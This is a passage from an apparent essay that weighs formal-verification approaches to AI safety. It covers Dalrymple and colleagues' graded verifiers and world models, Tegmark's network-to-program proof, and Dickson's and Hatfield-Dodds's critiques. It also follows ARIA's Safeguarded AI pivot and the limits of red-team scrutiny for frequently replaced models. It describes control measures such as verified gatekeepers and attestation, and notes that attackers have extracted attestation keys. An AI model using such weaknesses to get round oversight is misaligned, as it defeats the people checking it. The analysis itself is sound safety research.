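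Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component on a scale. For the verifier, the scale runs from level 0, with no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, with a proof short enough for people to read. Ordinary testing is near the bottom, and they consider only the top three levels strong enough. The highest-level specification would capture everything people might want in every context, but they don't think every use requires it. They suggest starting with narrower goals, such as DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens, or AI chips that provably stop working outside a permitted area.

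They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and engineers reduced the rate to under 0.4 per cent once they understood the theory better. This is an impressive record, but it falls far short of the standard for ciphers. A chance of 0.4 per cent is one in 250, about the same as the chance of guessing an eight-bit key at the first attempt.

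Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a world model can include its own uncertainty, in answer to the objection that the world is too complicated to model. If the model's chance of being wrong at each step is at most ε, a plan that it shows to be safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With an error of one in a million per step, a plan of 1,000 steps has at least a 99.9 per cent chance of being safe. With an error of one in 1,000, that minimum falls to about 37 per cent. The formula is correct, but somebody still has to find ε for situations that haven't occurred yet.

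They also argue that an AI that can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans must be able to predict the world well, so good enough world models must be possible. Two things weaken this argument. An attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan that works, while a verifier has to cover everything the AI might propose. A predictor in an AI's weights is also no use to people who need a world model they can read.

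Max Tegmark, who co-wrote the paper, wants the law to require quantitative guarantees. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, he compares AI with medicines, which companies can't sell without measuring their risks. He also describes a way to replace a network with something easier to verify. His team's software analyzed a small network that had learned to add, wrote a Python program that did the same job, and proved that the program adds any two numbers correctly. The proof applies only to the program, so users have to run that instead of the network. Tegmark calls this a toy example. Addition has an exact specification, unlike most of what people ask a chatbot to do.

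### Proofs about symbols and machines in the world

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, doubts that anyone will soon have strong proofs about AI systems in the physical world. He points out that mathematicians prove things about symbols, and that even successful uses of formal verification cover only the software. Engineers verified the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but they did not prove that the rover would land safely. By the figures he cites, about half of all Mars missions have failed and software accounts for about 20 per cent of the risk, so perfect software would reduce the failure rate from 50 per cent to about 40.

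Dickson thinks the most serious threats are also the hardest to model. He argues that to prove a new DNA sequence is harmless, one would have to simulate a human body for years. In 2022, researchers simulated one very simple cell for 20 minutes, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Somebody would also have to measure the body's starting state. When Google mapped a millionth of a human brain, the data filled 1.4 petabytes, so a whole brain would need about a billion terabytes.

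A commenter on Dickson's article objected that Dickson was attacking a much bolder claim than Dalrymple and colleagues made. A synthesiser can refuse to make certain pathogens by comparing each order with a list, without simulating anybody. The correction is fair, and a verifier can use a list of sequences as an exact specification. But the list won't include a dangerous virus that nobody has seen before, and Dickson is right that no simple comparison would recognise one.

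He also asks how a customer could know that a proof applies to the machine in front of her, or to the chatbot she is using over the internet. Attestation and proofs of inference now partly solve this problem, although attackers have extracted attestation keys with cheap equipment. Neither method would reveal that a manufacturer had wired a DNA synthesiser differently from the plans.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a related criticism in another talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He likes the idea of using AI to write verified software, but denies that this can replace work on AI safety. He thinks a developer that offered only verified tools couldn't compete with rivals that offered generally capable AI.

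### What became of the British programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed a programme called Safeguarded AI with £59 million. The original plan, published in early 2024, was to show that AI could do valuable work in areas such as power grids under mathematical guarantees. Dalrymple, the programme's first director, hoped this would help build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

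In late 2025 the agency cancelled the part of the programme that would have paid a team to develop specialised AI. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models had improved faster than he expected and would probably learn many of the necessary skills without ARIA's help. The agency moved the £18 million set aside for this work to tools for writing and checking proofs.

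The programme narrowed again in 2026. In May its new director, Ammann, wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, and made cybersecurity the first application. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* adds that rapid progress had disproved one of the programme's hypotheses, that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. ARIA also dropped a planned funding round for applications to physical systems. It was still inviting proposals in the autumn, and the programme is due to end in late 2027.

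ARIA attributes these changes to the pace of AI progress, not to a failed proof, so they don't show that Dalrymple's idea was unworkable. But they do shift the programme's first proofs from what an AI does in the world to the software it writes, which people can more often specify exactly. Ammann points to the seL4 kernel, which withstood sustained attacks by testers, along with other verified components, on real machines that included a crewed helicopter. She expects AI-assisted proofs to make such work much faster, but notes that people will then have to examine the specifications and assumptions even more carefully.

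### One model and very many users

A frontier model resembles a cipher in one important way, which is that very many people use the same weights and can share the cost of examining them. Suppose a company spent $58 million, as much as NIST spent on AES in 22 years, on assurance for a model with 100 million users. Even if it replaced the model every six months and spent the same amount on each new one, the cost would be $1.16 per user per year. If it spent twenty times as much, the cost would be about $23.

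Having only six months is a much bigger problem for the record of attacks. Dalrymple based his decision on the last four or five frontier models, which all came out within about a year, whereas AES has stayed the same since 2001. In the earlier invented example of new ciphers, about 0.3 per cent of the designs that survived ten years of public review were flawed. After six months, 25 per cent of the surviving designs would be flawed.

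A popular model may get more attention in six months than an obscure cipher gets in years, since users start trying to get around its rules on the first day. Some of what they learn applies to the next model, because developers reuse training methods. But the next model has different weights and new abilities, so an attack that failed on the old one may succeed on it. And when a company keeps a model's weights secret, most outsiders can only send requests and study the answers, while anyone can read the full AES specification.

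A hospital or a power company could ask for a model that stays unchanged for ten years, and researchers could then build a record of attacks on it. But by the end the model would be ten years out of date, and the researchers would still have to agree on which results counted as breaks.
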